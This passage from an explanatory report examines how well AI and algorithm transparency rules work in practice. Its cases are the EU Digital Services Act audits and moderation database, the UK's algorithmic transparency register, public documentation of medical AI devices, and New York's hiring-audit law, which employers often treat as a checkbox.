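Another part of the DSA, closer to the bank's refusal letter, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently and assessed the systems' performance in different ways, so the value of an audit depended on which firm did it. Suppose a video site tells users that it recommends videos "based on your activity". One auditor might accept this as a main parameter, while another might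 expect the site to disclose that it gives far more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they like.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law, and gaps in coverage that it considers illegitimate. It also credits some audit reports with publishing the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. Readers can then object to a benchmark they think is too low, which they can't do when a report gives only a "positive" verdict.

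The auditors' backgrounds may be part of the difficulty. Most of the firms, including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and FTI Consulting, have experience mainly in financial and sustainability reporting, as DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes in a comparison of how platforms disclose influencers' paid posts. The firms may develop common criteria as they gain experience. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) already compares the next round of reports, on 21 platforms and two search engines, although KPMG is not a neutral judge of its own industry.

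### A database of moderation decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to explain individual decisions to remove or restrict content, and to send the explanations to a public database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million explanations that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 41 per second. All eight platforms met the legal requirements, but most left optional fields blank even where the missing details were important. The form caused some of the confusion because it had no field to show that a platform had acted against a whole account instead of a single post, so platforms had to choose "other" and explain in free text.

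Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The two disclosures may have defined "fully automated" differently. If they didn't, at least one was wrong, and finding out which would require the platforms' internal records.

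This kind of check takes little work and needs no cooperation from the company. If the bank told its regulator that officers review every refusal, but told applicants that a computer made the decision automatically, anyone with both documents would have grounds for a complaint. The check would not catch a company that gives the same false answer everywhere.

### The UK's register of government algorithms

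The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing how and why they use algorithmic tools. It was voluntary until 2024, when the government made it mandatory for central departments. By May 2025, public bodies had published 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125, and an unofficial collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, contains 136 records from 73 bodies.

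The jump from six records to 59 is good evidence that making the standard mandatory increased disclosure, but it does not show how many tools still lack a record. The 136 records average fewer than two per body, which could mean that most bodies use few tools or that they report few of the ones they use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication might endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or let people game a process. Some of those exemptions are clearly necessary, but they make a missing record harder to interpret. An auditor could estimate coverage by sampling tools from procurement contracts and staff interviews, then looking for the matching records.

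New York City has the same difficulty with its own software. In 2026, the state Comptroller's office found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. However, the total could rise every year even if agencies left out the most controversial ones.

Less is known about whether the UK records help anyone. According to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the service analysed published records in March 2026 to evaluate how well they increase public understanding and trust. Such an analysis can show whether the text is complete and readable, but finding out what people understand would take a test with readers, like the one for medicine leaflets. The government has also worked with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for AI expertise, on a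 review of the standard.

### Medical devices

Public information about medical AI is patchy even when a regulator has cleared the product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study design was missing for 47% of them, the size of the training sample for more than half, and demographic information for 96%. Data from randomised clinical trials were reported for only six devices, and patient outcomes for three.

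A hospital that treats mainly elderly people could not tell from most of this material whether a device had been tested on patients like its own. The companies may still have given this information to the FDA, which can see confidential files.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products against a detailed questionnaire on transparency. The best product scored 60.9% and the worst 6.4%. Some of the questions show where disclosure tends to stop:

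| Information | Products that disclosed it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What data goes into the product | 14 |
| What output it gives | 14 |
| A summary of the method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from geographically | 5 |
| The number of samples in each class | 5 |
| How people labelled the data | 3 |
| When the training data was collected | 3 |

Every company disclosed what a buyer needs to know to operate its product, but far fewer disclosed enough for a buyer to judge whether the product's results apply elsewhere. The four products without scientific publications scored lowest. The score therefore partly reflects whether a company has published research, and a safe product from a company that publishes nothing would score badly.

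Companies may not always have the missing information. In an earlier trial of a similar questionnaire, *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, three medical tools scored 59% to 67%. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the main obstacles were business constraints and a lack of information about third-party datasets. A disclosure rule can push companies to disclose despite business constraints, but a developer that bought an undocumented dataset may have no honest answer except "unknown".

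### How checkbox compliance arises

Organisations can often decide whether a rule applies to them. Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered questions for *Null Compliance*, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Under a similar rule, the bank could argue that its loan officers make the decisions and treat the score as one factor among several. An auditor could test that claim by checking the document system's record of which files the officers had opened.

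Other documents satisfy a rule but reach few readers. The Cornell students had often clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice, and 19 looking for an audit, before giving up. Employers had put these documents in website footers, FAQs and PDFs, among privacy policies and diversity statements. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply for a job. Australian government agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Disclosures that few people read can still be useful. Hardly anyone will browse 353 million moderation decisions, but researchers can learn a lot by analysing them with a computer.

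Vague criteria let an auditor choose an easy test. New York's rules specify which numbers an audit must contain, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The recommender audits under the DSA also lacked settled definitions of the key terms. A superficial audit may therefore comply with the rules, which makes it hard to fault the auditor.

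Both laws also let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, which creates the same pressure towards leniency as in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, although X's negative result shows that a paid auditor can still be critical. A more direct problem in New York is that clients control what happens to the results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results, so the public did not benefit even if the auditor was honest.

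Employers have a financial reason not to publish their results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and plaintiffs could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence.

The ratio has in effect become a target, even though Local Law 144 doesn't set one. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Employers may be publishing only favourable results, or choosing data that produce them. One employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Targets can also encourage mediocrity, as with large AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, or lead to symbolic adoption, as with some ISO certificates.

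### Corrections that followed a check

Some checks changed what organisations disclosed or did. When the Cornell team emailed employers to confirm its findings, two supplied audit reports that the search had missed. The Comptroller's test calls exposed a fault in the complaints system, and the city has agreed to fix it. Preparing evidence for an outsider can have the same effect, even when the law doesn't require it. Anthropic's preparations for METR helped it find a fourth security incident.

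Evidence that disclosure rules improved the products themselves is harder to find. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City to comply, but still used them elsewhere. This could have helped or hurt applicants in the city, depending on whether the tools were biased. Researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination overall, because most employers have published nothing and some that published results have since overwritten them. A public archive of every audit would at least let researchers track each tool from year to year.
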